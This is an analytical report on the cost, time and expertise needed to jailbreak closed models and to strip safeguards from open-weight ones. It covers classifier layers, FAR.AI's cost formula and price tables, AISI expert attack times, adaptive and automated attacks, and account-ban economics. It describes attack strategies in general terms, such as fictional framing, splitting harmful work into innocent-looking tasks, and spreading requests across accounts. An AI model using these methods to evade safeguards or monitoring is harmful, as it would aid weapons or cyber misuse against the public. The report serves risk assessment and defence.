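# The cost and speed of jailbreaking closed and open-weight AI models

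## Closed and open-weight models, and what an attacker has to overcome in each

Jailbreaking means getting past an AI model's safeguards so that it answers requests its developer meant it to refuse, such as a request for help with a weapon or a cyberattack. How much money, time and skill this takes depends heavily on whether the developer keeps the model on its own servers or lets people download it.

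A language model is stored as a large file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these billions of numbers, which then determine how the model behaves. Anyone with the file and strong enough hardware can run the model. Outsiders never get the file for a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Claude. They send text to a server, where the developer or a licensed host runs the model, and receive only the answer. With an open-weight model, such as Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, anyone can download the weights, run them, alter them and pass them on. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos compares a model to a helper, saying that some companies control how people deal with it while others let people take it home and do whatever they want with it.

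### One harmful request inside a closed system

Suppose someone wants attack code for a flaw in a hospital's network software and tries to get it from a closed model.

The attacker first needs an account. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) mentions defences against fraudulent sign-ups but gives no figures for how many they catch. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which OpenAI released with the model in September, gives the fullest public description of what happens once a request arrives. OpenAI runs a fast classifier over the conversation. A classifier is a separate model, or a detector on the main model's internal signals, that flags or blocks harmful material. This one only sorts by topic. If the conversation touches on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, the system escalates it to a slower, more careful monitor, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner. When one of Anthropic's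 classifiers detects a likely request for malware, the system can add instructions that steer Claude's answer instead of blocking it.

The main model may then decline, as developers teach it to do in refusal training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a refusal rate of 91.5% on a set of cyber jailbreak tests, so roughly one attempt in twelve still got an answer. The rate for the older GPT-5.6 Sol was 59%. The jailbreak tests in the system card leave out the production classifiers, so figures of that kind describe the model alone, which is easier to beat than the system an attacker would face.

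If the model starts to answer, further classifiers monitor its internal activity as it writes. When the pattern looks dangerous, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check examines the content and either blocks the answer or lets it continue. The safety reasoner also assigns the response to a threat category and blocks it if that category is high-risk.

Even after an attacker gets an answer, the developer can still review the account. Once an account crosses a risk threshold, OpenAI may review it automatically and in some cases by hand. The company can then monitor the user more closely, switch the account to a setting in which the model refuses more requests, or ban it. It can also ask the user to apply for trusted access, a programme that gives verified people fewer restrictions. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and searches the summaries for misuse that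 looks harmless one message at a time.

The classifiers seem to provide much of the protection. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) compared a guard model, which is a classifier that runs as a separate model, with six other add-on safeguards. The guard model cut the attack success rate from 74% on the undefended model to 3%, while five of the other six safeguards made no measurable difference.

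Layers of defense help most when they fail on different attacks. If three layers each miss one attack in ten, and their misses are unrelated, only one attack in a thousand gets through all three. If all three miss the same attacks, one in ten still gets through. For this reason, OpenAI trains the model's refusals on biology separately from its classifiers.

Not every request goes through all of these safeguards, however. OpenAI's two-stage monitor covers only the topics named above. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, found that models were much easier to jailbreak on subjects other than biological misuse. Basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent systems, while others took specialists many hours. An assessor therefore learns fairly little from knowing only that a model is closed, because the difficulty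 of jailbreaking it depends on the developer, the model and the type of request.

### The same request to a downloaded copy

Now the attacker downloads an open-weight model and asks for the same attack code. The developer has no account to review and no classifier between the user and the model. A developer can release filters with the weights, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone running the model can trivially switch them off. Only the refusal training remains, and it is stored in the weights, which the attacker can modify.

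The attacker can therefore try to remove the safeguards by changing the weights so that the model no longer refuses. The UK AI Security Institute found that basic techniques do this cheaply. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), many users will lack the skill or the incentive, and the worry is about highly motivated people. That applies to removing the safeguards, but an attacker can also download a model that someone else has already modified. CBS News reported that the model-sharing site Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", a nickname for models modified this way. This count is a crude measure and probably includes many small or duplicate models, but it does show that an attacker can get such a model with less skill than removing the safeguards would take.

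An assessor of an open-weight model should therefore test more than the released version. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) advises developers to plan for the full range of altered versions users might make, because tests that only prompt the released model and read its answers give a lower bound on the worst case. A high refusal rate at release is weak evidence of what a determined user will get from the model a month later.

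### Why a jailbreak needs upkeep and safeguard removal does not

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request its safeguards should block, without changing the model. Typically the attacker wraps the forbidden request in extra text.

A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain, whereas some jailbreaks work for only a single question. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), an announcement by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, calls it a "reusable key". Studies define the term differently. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind that announcement, requires success on at least 75% of the requests in one of five domains. The UK AI Security Institute looks for answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think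 tank CNAS, requires the same added text to work across many different requests, perhaps in unrelated domains. Two reports of "a universal jailbreak" may therefore describe different achievements, and their costs can't be compared without first checking the thresholds used.

Because a jailbreak is part of the input, the attacker has to get it past every layer of defense again with each request, and each request gives the developer another chance to notice. OpenAI relies on this in its threat model for biological weapons, which treats a single bad answer slipping past one layer as a lesser concern because an attacker would probably need repeated, tailored help over many steps. If each request carried a hypothetical 2% chance of a ban, an account would have about a 13% chance of surviving 100 requests (0.98^100).

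The developer can also patch the system, which stops a known jailbreak for all users at once, and rerun old jailbreaks against new models to check that they still fail. It can even withdraw the model. According to CNAS, after reports in June 2026 that researchers at Amazon and elsewhere had jailbroken Claude Fable 5, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using the model and Anthropic cut off all public access. Access was back by mid-July, when Timm and colleagues tested the model.

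Safeguard removal needs no such upkeep, because the altered file works for as long as someone keeps a copy. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI releases. When an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI restored the previous version. It cannot take back gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because that model is open-weight and has more than 3 million downloads a month.

Someone has to remove the refusals from each open-weight model separately, so an attacker who wants the abilities of next year's model will have to remove its refusals too, or wait for someone else to do it.

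People can jailbreak open-weight models as well. The security company Mindgard spent a week jailbreaking Kimi 2.6, an earlier Moonshot model, and told CBS News that the process was simple. The developer can't patch a private copy of a model, so even this weaker method keeps working on it.

### The attacker's bill

The attacker's costs fall into five parts.

| Part of the bill | Closed model | Downloaded open-weight model |
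|---|---|---|
| Finding a way in | Searching for a jailbreak that passes every layer | Removing the refusals, or finding a copy that someone has already altered |
| Using it | Usage fees, including fees for failed attempts | Very little beyond running costs |
| Losing accounts | New accounts, and new identities where the developer checks them | None |
| Starting again after a patch | A new search, at a time the attacker can't choose | None for that copy |
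| Running the model | Already in the usage fees | Hardware, bought or rented, and the skill to set it up |

Most published figures cover only the cost of finding a jailbreak. For a closed model, Timm and colleagues treat this roughly as the cost of one attempt, times the number of candidate jailbreaks an attacker tries before one works, times the number of attempts spent on each candidate. The last factor is easy to overlook, but establishing that a jailbreak works reliably, and not just once, can take a hundred or more trials. Attackers can also choose between models, so the relevant cost is often that of jailbreaking the weakest model that is good enough for the job. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that attackers may also use open-weight models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, where the closed models' developer can't see them doing it.

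The cost of using a jailbreak depends on how well it works. One that just clears a 75% success threshold still fails on about a quarter of requests. Earlier research also found that jailbroken models gave worse answers, a loss known as the "jailbreak tax". Timm and colleagues cite newer work in which the tax disappears as models become more capable, so an assessor shouldn't count on a jailbreak making a model's answers worse.

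Running the model is the only expense that is clearly higher for an attacker using an open-weight model. The largest open-weight models need far more memory than a home computer has. A closed model's usage fee already includes the cost of running it, so adding that cost separately would count it twice.

### Money, time and expertise

An attack can be cheap but still impractical for most people, so an assessor should separately record its cost, the time it takes and the expertise it requires.

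Timm and colleagues estimate that finding a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5, a closed model, costs about $58. That figure assumes the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit, for which specialists collected and adapted 67 techniques and automated the way they are combined. For anyone else, it is useful only as a measure of relative difficulty. The results also suggest that skill helps considerably. Of 1,000 random combinations, 63 (about 6%) were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with 385 (77%) of the 500 that one experienced tester put together from the same techniques.

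The UK AI Security Institute measures expert working time rather than dollars. Its testers took 10 minutes to jailbreak one system and over 7 hours to jailbreak another, and the two systems were released six months apart. For the second, the expert had to invent a new jailbreak, and the institute expects that a novice would need far longer. A dollar figure would make that attack look trivial, because seven hours of wages is a small sum.

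Working time also differs from elapsed time. Three people working for a day and one person working for three days put in the same effort, but the second attack gives the developer more time to notice. Elapsed time also grows when a jailbreak has to work on long tasks. According to CNAS, the UK institute jailbroke Claude Fable 5 for single exchanges within hours, but needed days to extend the jailbreak to tasks in which the model acts over many steps.

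People with little expertise can also use jailbreaks that experts develop. CNAS proposes judging a jailbreak's severity partly by how many people could obtain or reproduce it, from a single sophisticated team up to anyone who can read a published prompt. Developers of closed models patch the exact prompts that circulate widely, so Timm and colleagues expected verbatim copies to work less well. An altered open-weight model, by contrast, keeps working after it is published, and later users need only enough skill to download and run it.

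### Between the two poles

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes model access as a spectrum. Two arrangements in the middle of that spectrum can mislead an assessor who classifies models as either closed or open.

In the first, a developer keeps the weights but lets customers fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own examples, through the developer's servers. Researchers have used such services to weaken safeguards in closed models, and FAR.AI's newsletter *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* reports that combining fine-tuning with jailbreaks removes safeguards more effectively than fine-tuning on harmful data alone. The attacker can come close to removing the safeguards, but the developer can still screen the training examples, run classifiers on the fine-tuned model's answers, and close the account.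 Attacking such a model therefore seems similar to attacking other closed models, but with an easier way in, provided the developer applies these defenses to fine-tuned models, which an assessor should check.

In the second, a company hosts an open-weight model and sells access to it. The host can add classifiers, keep logs and ban users, much as the developer of a closed model can. A user of that service may face most of the layers described above and save the cost of hardware. But the host's safeguards apply only to its own customers. Anyone it bans can download the same weights or go to another host, including one that deliberately runs an altered copy. The host's defences therefore determine how much money and effort it takes to misuse its service, but misusing the model need take no more than downloading it, removing its refusals and running it privately.

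## Measuring how much a jailbreak of a closed model costs

Anyone attacking a closed model must first find a jailbreak. The nonprofit FAR.AI estimates how many dollars an attacker would spend on queries to find one, while the UK AI Security Institute records how many hours its own experts need. The two methods can give different results. Claude Fable 5 withstood every attack in FAR.AI's July 2026 test, but the institute's experts had jailbroken it within a few hours a month earlier, at least for single questions.

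### FAR.AI's test of four models

Timm and colleagues attacked Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 with combinations of 67 mostly public techniques. Twenty-three of the techniques contain the harmful request, for instance inside a fictional setting. The other 44 disguise or reinforce the request, or follow up on the model's first reply. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so the team tried only 1,000 random combinations and 500 from an experienced tester, who did not tune those 500 to any particular model.

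The attacks had to extract answers to 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half are specific technical questions, reviewed by outside specialists, that have little or no legitimate use. The other half are less technical but state their harmful purpose openly. The 75% threshold applies to all 360 requests, so an attack that works on only one kind can't qualify as universal.

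Trying every attack on every request against four models would have taken more than two million runs. The team used three stages instead:

1. Each attack faced 8 requests per domain and went on if it worked on at least 4.
2. The survivors faced 24 new requests in that domain and again had to work on half.
3. Those that remained faced all 72 requests, with the threshold now at 75%.

An attack that works on three quarters of requests overall has about a 97% chance of succeeding on at least 4 of 8, so the first stage rarely discards an attack this good.

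Gemini 3.1 Pro held up better than Grok 4.5, but not well. Of the random combinations, 18 were universal for Gemini, compared with 63 for Grok, and of the tester's combinations, 231 were universal for Gemini, compared with 385 for Grok. None of the 1,500 combinations was universal for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol in any domain. The same was true of the older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which the team had tested two weeks earlier.

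The tester's skill raised the success rate without exposing new kinds of weakness. Across the ten pairings of Grok and Gemini with the five domains, random attacks did well in almost exactly the same places as the tester's attacks (a rank correlation of 0.93). An attacker with little experience could therefore find the same weak spots, but with more failed attempts.

Timm and colleagues also sent each request ten times without a jailbreak. Grok 4.5 answered 7 of the 36 technical radiological and nuclear requests at least once, so the jailbreak cost for some requests is zero. Claude Fable 5's system blocked every request before the model wrote anything. GPT-5.6 Sol's system blocked most biological and cyber requests that way, but few of the chemical or explosives requests, which the model itself had to refuse.

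### How far to trust the counts

The team used another model, GPT-5.4-mini, to grade the several hundred thousand answers. It checked whether each answer complied with the request, stayed on topic and contained enough of the harmful content on a prepared list. The team then labelled 600 answers by hand and rechecked every disagreement blind. The automated grader wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes, so the counts of successful attacks are probably too low.

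This matters most in biology, where the judge missed a third of the real successes. If it missed a third for every attack, an attack that worked on every biology request would score about 67% and fail the 75% threshold. The misses can't be spread that evenly, because the team found ten biological universal jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3. The rate also comes from only 60 hand-labelled successes. Even so, the absence of biological jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

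We don't know how often the judge misses real successes against models from the two strongest developers. The hand-labelled sample included 200 answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but after the second review none of them counted as a real success, so there was nothing from which to estimate the rate.

### From counts to dollars

The number of jailbreaks testers find depends on how many attacks they try, and an attacker needs only one jailbreak. Timm and colleagues therefore estimate the cost of finding the first one.

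The imagined attacker has FAR.AI's toolkit and takes combinations from the pool in random order, testing each one on 8 requests. If a combination works on at least half, the attacker extends the test to 103 requests, and stops searching at the first combination that passes this longer test. A standard sample-size calculation gives 103 as the number of trials needed to tell an attack that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time, with a 5% risk of accepting the weaker attack and an 80% chance of recognising the better one.

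The full formula adds a correction for near-duplicates to the three factors that make up the rough version:

cost = price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried × correction for near-duplicates

*Price per attempt* is the average fee for one query, worked out from the length of the text and the provider's prices.

Every candidate gets 8 attempts in the screen, and those that pass get another 95 each. If 5% pass, the average *attempts per candidate* is 8 + 0.05 × 95 = 12.75.

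*Candidates tried* depends on how common working jailbreaks are. The team gives each candidate a probability of passing both the screen and the longer test, then divides the number of candidates by the sum of those probabilities. If 1,000 candidates have probabilities that add up to 20, the attacker tries 50 on average to find one that passes both.

*The correction for near-duplicates* is 1 when the successful jailbreaks use different techniques and rises as the techniques overlap more, because ten jailbreaks that rely on the same trick are closer to one weakness than to ten.

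Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attempt costs $0.05, a candidate takes 12.75 attempts on average, one candidate in 50 works and the correction is 2. The expected cost is $0.05 × 12.75 × 50 × 2, or about $64. If better safeguards cut the share of working candidates to one in 500, the cost rises to about $640. Against the original safeguards, an attacker who skipped the screen and ran all 103 trials on every candidate would pay about $515, roughly eight times the $64.

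The near-duplicate correction is questionable because an attacker drawing at random from this pool would find one of ten near-copies as quickly as one of ten distinct jailbreaks. The correction therefore does not reflect what that attacker would spend. It makes more sense as an adjustment for how exposed the model is, because an attacker with a different collection of techniques may lack the one trick that works, and the developer may be able to stop all ten copies with a single patch.

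For real models, the method produces these estimates:

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

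The ranking of models by cost is much more reliable than the dollar estimates. When the team varied the size of the screen from 0 to 30 requests, the median cost for Grok 4.5 across the five domains ranged from $122 to $925, but Grok remained the cheapest model to jailbreak and Gemini the second cheapest. The estimates include only query fees, not the attacker's time or any accounts lost during the attack.

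### What "$58" and "over $14,200" mean

Unlike the figures in the table, FAR.AI's best-known prices, $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, are averages. Each is the amount spent on random search against the model, divided by the number of universal jailbreaks the search found. This implies totals of roughly $3,700 for Grok's 63 jailbreaks and $5,000 for Gemini's 18.

This kind of average falls whenever a search finds many jailbreaks, even if they are all minor variations on each other. It also counts jailbreaks that work in any of the five domains, while an attacker is usually interested in only one. Someone who wants Grok 4.5 to help with a cyberattack cannot use a jailbreak that works only on questions about explosives, so the $206 in the table is the better estimate of their cost.

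*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's announcement, adds another confusing figure, a cyber price of $24 for Grok. This also looks like an average cost per jailbreak found, counting only the money spent on cyber requests. The announcement also says the $58 attack extracted harmful information in every domain tested. The technical report doesn't support that, because it lists no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology, and most of the universal jailbreaks from the random search worked in only one domain.

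The figure of "over $14,200" is a minimum because Timm and colleagues found no random combination that worked against Claude Fable 5. They put an upper limit on the share of combinations that work into their cost formula. If 0.3% of all combinations worked, for example, a random sample of 1,000 would have about a 95% chance of containing at least one that did (1 − 0.997^1000). If the sample contains none, the true share is probably below 0.3%, and an attacker drawing at random would need to test more than 333 combinations on average. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of trials.

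So $14,200 is a lower bound on the average cost of one way of searching. A lucky attacker could pay less, and if no combination in the pool works, the search would never succeed. The bound doesn't apply to an attacker who searches differently.

The bound is also identical for every combination of model and domain in which no jailbreak was found, even though the providers charge different prices, and the technical report doesn't explain why. It gives an assessor no basis for ranking Claude Fable 5 against GPT-5.6 Sol, or for concluding that Grok's safeguards in biology are as strong as theirs.

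### What experts need in hours

The two jailbreaks that took the UK AI Security Institute 10 minutes and more than 7 hours were both for biological misuse, which developers defend against more heavily than almost anything else. In the 10-minute test, the expert only had to find and apply a publicly known weakness.

In a talk that FAR.AI published as *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), Xander Davies of the institute described a model that took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Jailbreak times for different companies' latest models ranged from about 30 minutes to 5 hours. Davies called attack time "a pretty rough metric".

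The 2026 measurements concern cyberattacks, so they are hard to compare with the earlier ones. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the institute took six hours to develop a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version.

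OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes several rounds of testing on GPT-5.6 Sol in which the institute reported jailbreaks and OpenAI patched them. The institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours, and expected further testing to find more. However, its testers could read the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitor and the exact wording of its policy, and could immediately see what the classifiers had flagged. An outsider would have to infer all of this from blocked requests.

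The Claude Fable 5 result is more limited. According to the institute, in Anthropic's system card for the model, about two more days of work after the first few hours produced a jailbreak that sometimes got the model through several steps of an attack, but the testers could not reliably complete long tasks. The institute warned that it had worked in a short window and had to adapt its methods as it went, and that it did not consider the time comparable with those from its tests of other models.

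| System | Subject | Expert time | What the experts achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier unnamed system | Biological misuse | 10 minutes | Universal jailbreak, using a known weakness |
| Unnamed system six months later | Biological misuse | Over 7 hours | Universal jailbreak, using a new method |
| GPT-5.5 | Cyber | 6 hours | Universal jailbreak, including tasks with many steps |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Cyber | Often within hours, with inside information | Universal jailbreaks in every round |
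| Claude Fable 5 | Cyber | A few hours, then about 2 days | Single answers, then partial success on longer tasks |

The third column is not evidence of a trend, because the subject, access and definition of success all change from row to row. The fairest comparison is between the first two systems, and UK AI Security Institute researchers attribute differences like that one mainly to how much effort a company puts into its defences. More capable models were not much harder to attack in a public jailbreaking competition, where differences in general capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness.

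### Passing a fixed test and falling to an expert

The two measures gave different results for GPT-5.5. FAR.AI ran 1,500 attacks against it in the summer of 2026 and found no universal jailbreak, whereas the institute had found one in six hours in April. OpenAI's updates in between may explain part of the difference, but the tests also measure different things.

FAR.AI chose every attack in advance. If the model refused, the attack failed and the testers moved on to the next one. An expert at the institute, by contrast, can study the refusal, change the attack and try again. Timm and colleagues deliberately left out such adaptive methods because running a new search against each live model is feasible for a handful of requests but not for a test of this size. They note that adaptive methods can be particularly effective against the best-defended models, where fixed attacks stop making progress.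 In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's Adam Gleave also says that the test is deliberately not as hard as it could be.

In February 2026 the institute introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated method that refines an attack using only the system's responses, without access to the model's weights. According to CNAS, the method made jailbreaks easier to find again after defenses had improved.

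Adaptive attacks on Anthropic's models have worked much better than fixed ones. *A red team study of Anthropic Fable 5 Opus 4.8 models* (2026) describes automated attempts to get the models to answer 7,826 harmful requests. Fixed disguises almost always failed. The strongest adaptive search got Claude Opus 4.8 to answer 11.5% of the requests, while the highest success rate against Claude Fable 5 was 6.1%. These are successes on individual requests, far short of a universal jailbreak, but they amount to roughly 900 answers from Opus 4.8 and 480 from Fable 5.

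FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Opus 4.8, but Anthropic's own automated attacker completed 57% of a set of short cyber tasks with it. With Claude Fable 5, the attacker completed 5%. It could take up to 400 turns, break a task into smaller pieces and backtrack whenever the safeguards blocked it. Some of the tasks were simple and had legitimate uses, so the 57% doesn't mean that more than half of all serious requests would succeed. It does show that a patient attacker may get help with some tasks even when FAR.AI's test finds no universal jailbreak.

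Adaptation doesn't guarantee success, though. Anthropic also ran a public competition that offered rewards for jailbreaking Opus 4.8 behind safeguards similar to Fable 5's. By early June 2026 it had drawn about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic equates to around 1,000 hours of work. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, and only two attacks succeeded on single tasks. Participants couldn't automate their attacks through the developer interface or rewind a conversation after a block, which made jailbreaking harder. A specialist company, Trajectory Labs, spent about five days trying Boundary Point Jailbreaking on similar safeguards and got some single answers but no universal jailbreak. It also needed five days to adapt an earlier attack to work on one browser-exploitation task.

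Anthropic says it expects its classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. By that standard, they seem to have failed to protect single answers, which the institute obtained within a few hours. They seem to have come closer to the standard on long tasks, where the institute still had no reliable success after two more days. The safeguards may have changed between the institute's test in June and FAR.AI's in July, because Anthropic withdrew and redeployed the model in that period.

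Expert attacks can also cost far less than FAR.AI's lower bound. At a hypothetical $300 an hour, six hours of an expert's time would cost $1,800. The model is then protected by the small number of people who could do the work and the chance that the developer notices a stream of blocked requests and bans the account. Automated search requires less skill but more computing power. OpenAI spent the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on A100 chips, a common type of AI processor, looking for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 and its safeguards. Few attackers could match that, but an attacker needs only one of the many weaknesses the developer is trying to find.

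A low price on FAR.AI's test is therefore strong evidence that a model is easy to misuse, since even an attacker who never adapts can jailbreak it. A high price is much weaker evidence of safety, so for a model that passes, the assessor needs results from experts who adapt their attacks, including what access they had and how long they tried.

### Later models and newer rankings

Prices like these go out of date quickly. The security company F5 runs a separate ranking of model security. In August 2026, F5 Labs' *Capability Is Closing the Open-Closed Gap, Security Is Not* (2026) ranked the newly added Claude Fable 5 at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom, in line with FAR.AI's result. A more recent version, F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, ranks Grok 4.7 High third. F5 sells security products and its scores are not in dollars, so the two rankings aren't interchangeable. But the difference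 between the two Grok models' rankings is large enough that the $58 for Grok 4.5 can't be assumed to apply to a later Grok model without testing it.

OpenAI has also replaced GPT-5.6 Sol, with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra describes it as significantly more robust to jailbreaks, including over long tasks, based on internal and external testing. The overview gives neither a price nor an attack time, so it is evidence that jailbreaking has become harder, but not of how much harder.

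The newest broad comparison is the Safety Index, which the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched on 1 December 2026. *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes the index's five evaluations, one of which tests whether refusals withstand common jailbreaking techniques. A model scores well by refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Refusals carry more weight, but if answers to harmless requests didn't count, a model that refused everything would come first.

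Unlike FAR.AI's test, the index covers both closed and open-weight models. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through the developer's own service, with whatever safeguards run there, and runs open-weight models locally without separate classifiers. These are the conditions an attacker would meet with each kind of model. However, the testers do not remove the refusal training from the open-weight models, so those scores apply to an attacker who uses a downloaded model without modifying it.

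Another limitation of the index is that it measures how often models refuse, which can't be converted into a cost without knowing how many attempts an attacker makes and what each attempt costs. Two models with the same overall score may also differ in how well they resist jailbreaks, because one may offset a lower refusal score with a higher score for harmless answers. The jailbreaking evaluation result is therefore more useful than the combined score for estimating attack cost.

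### Whether a jailbroken model gives worse answers

All these measures count a jailbreak as successful once the model gives a harmful answer. FAR.AI's testers checked that answers were specific and relevant, but not that they were correct. If jailbreaking made a model much less capable, an attacker could pay $206 and get instructions that don't work.

Nikolić, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, proposed a way to measure this loss. They took an open-weight model, Llama 3.1 70B, and made it refuse questions with checkable answers, including school mathematics. They then jailbroke it and compared its accuracy with that of the original model. The tax is the share of the original accuracy that disappears:

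tax = (original accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / original accuracy

If a hypothetical model normally gets 80% of questions right and a jailbroken version gets 60%, the jailbreak tax is 25%. The calculation excludes questions that the jailbroken model still refuses, so refusals aren't counted as a loss of ability.

That work is of doubtful relevance to current models. The newer *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), by Zhu, Wang, Bao and colleagues, reports that the tax disappears.

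OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol support the same conclusion, on a task closer to real misuse. The company took the best universal jailbreak from its automated search and ran it on CyberGym, a benchmark in which a model has to reproduce known flaws in open-source software. With blocking switched off, the model succeeded on 83.0% of tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. The formula above gives a tax of 0.7%.

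With blocking switched on, the same jailbreak succeeded on only 10.0% of the CyberGym tasks in OpenAI's first round of testing, and on none after further patches. The model had lost almost none of its skill, but the classifiers kept interrupting the work. An assessor who saw only the 10% success rate might attribute it to a jailbreak tax, and so underestimate what an attacker could do after getting around the classifiers.

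Long tasks can still be harder to complete with a narrow jailbreak. OpenAI expects serious cyber misuse to take dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. If an attacker needs a new jailbreak for each exchange, performance falls and costs rise steeply, which is why the company concentrates on blocking universal jailbreaks.

On most of Anthropic's services, when the classifiers flag a request to Claude Fable 5, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. On a test of building working exploits for the Firefox browser, the model underlying Fable 5 succeeded in 88.4% of trials with its safeguards off, and Opus 4.8 succeeded in 8.8%. Someone who gets a harmful answer through Fable 5 may therefore have jailbroken only the weaker model, so a tester has to check which model wrote the answer before counting it as a jailbreak of Fable 5.

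## Counting the cost of account bans, monitoring and identity checks

FAR.AI's dollar estimates leave out what an attacker loses when a provider notices the failed attempts and closes the account. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) introduced an automated attack in February 2026. Its paper, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, reports that the attack got past Anthropic's classifiers with about 660,000 queries, costing roughly $330, on accounts exempt from bans.

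Each query cost a twentieth of a cent, so fees were hardly an obstacle. Account bans normally would have been, because AISI expects repeated flags on a standard account to lead to a ban. The attack also required expertise. It took months to develop, and a researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with AISI's help.

### How failed attempts become evidence

People searching for a jailbreak fail much more often than they succeed, and with a closed model every failed attempt passes through the provider's servers. A single blocked request is weak evidence of misuse, because a novelist or a security engineer can trigger a classifier by accident. A run of forty blocked requests in an hour, each a slight rewording of the one before, is much less likely to be innocent.

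The simplest evidence comes from a single account. The provider can count how often the account is flagged and compare its requests with each other. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of attackers who send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one will work. Seen alone, any of those variations might look like an odd question.

An attacker can spread the requests over several accounts, so providers also look for links between accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes an account whose operators logged in through the same proxies as a group of already banned accounts. A shared payment card can also link accounts. The largest fraudulent networks in the report used disposable email addresses and virtual or stolen cards, presumably to avoid such links.

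Attackers lose more from a ban when a company links their accounts, because they can also lose accounts that were never flagged. Anthropic traced nine accounts to a Russian freelance team that was building software for attack drones, and the team had used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work. When networks resell access to Claude, Anthropic tries to identify the organisation behind the accounts and act against all of them together instead of banning them one by one.

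### Checking one exchange or watching many

A classifier that checks one exchange at a time can stop a harmful answer before the user sees it, but it can miss an attack spread over many exchanges. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against roughly 30 organisations. The group divided each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate in isolation, and its operators claimed to be doing defensive testing for cybersecurity firms. The AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work, at a peak rate of several operations per second. The sustained activity eventually triggered detection, but by then the group had broken into a handful of its targets.

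AISI recommends monitoring batches of traffic because better classifiers alone may not stop an attack like its own. OpenAI's investigators also look for patterns of behaviour rather than isolated exchanges, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse*.

Blocking an answer in real time keeps it from the user, but it also immediately shows an attacker what the classifier catches. Later review does not give the attacker that feedback and can draw on weeks of context and a person's judgement, but by then the user already has the answers. One subscriber, probably a consultant in Bamako, used Claude to build a mass surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. Anthropic banned the account, but the ban did not affect the finished platform, which runs on the service's own computers with a local model.

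Real-time blocking and investigations work best together. In May 2026 one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application on making the chikungunya virus more transmissible. The block led investigators to a platform that dozens of life-science researchers were using to reach Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Investigations can also improve real-time blocking. After banning the accounts behind one cybercrime operation, Anthropic (2025) built a classifier for that kind of activity.

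### Putting a price on bans

Suppose an attacker needs 10,000 test queries to find a jailbreak, the classifiers flag 60% of them, and the provider bans an account after 20 flags. These numbers are invented, as are the prices below. The search produces 6,000 flags, enough for 300 bans, so the attacker needs about 300 accounts:

accounts needed = queries × share flagged / flags before a ban

Each account lasts for about 33 queries. The cost of the bans is the number of accounts multiplied by the price of replacing one:

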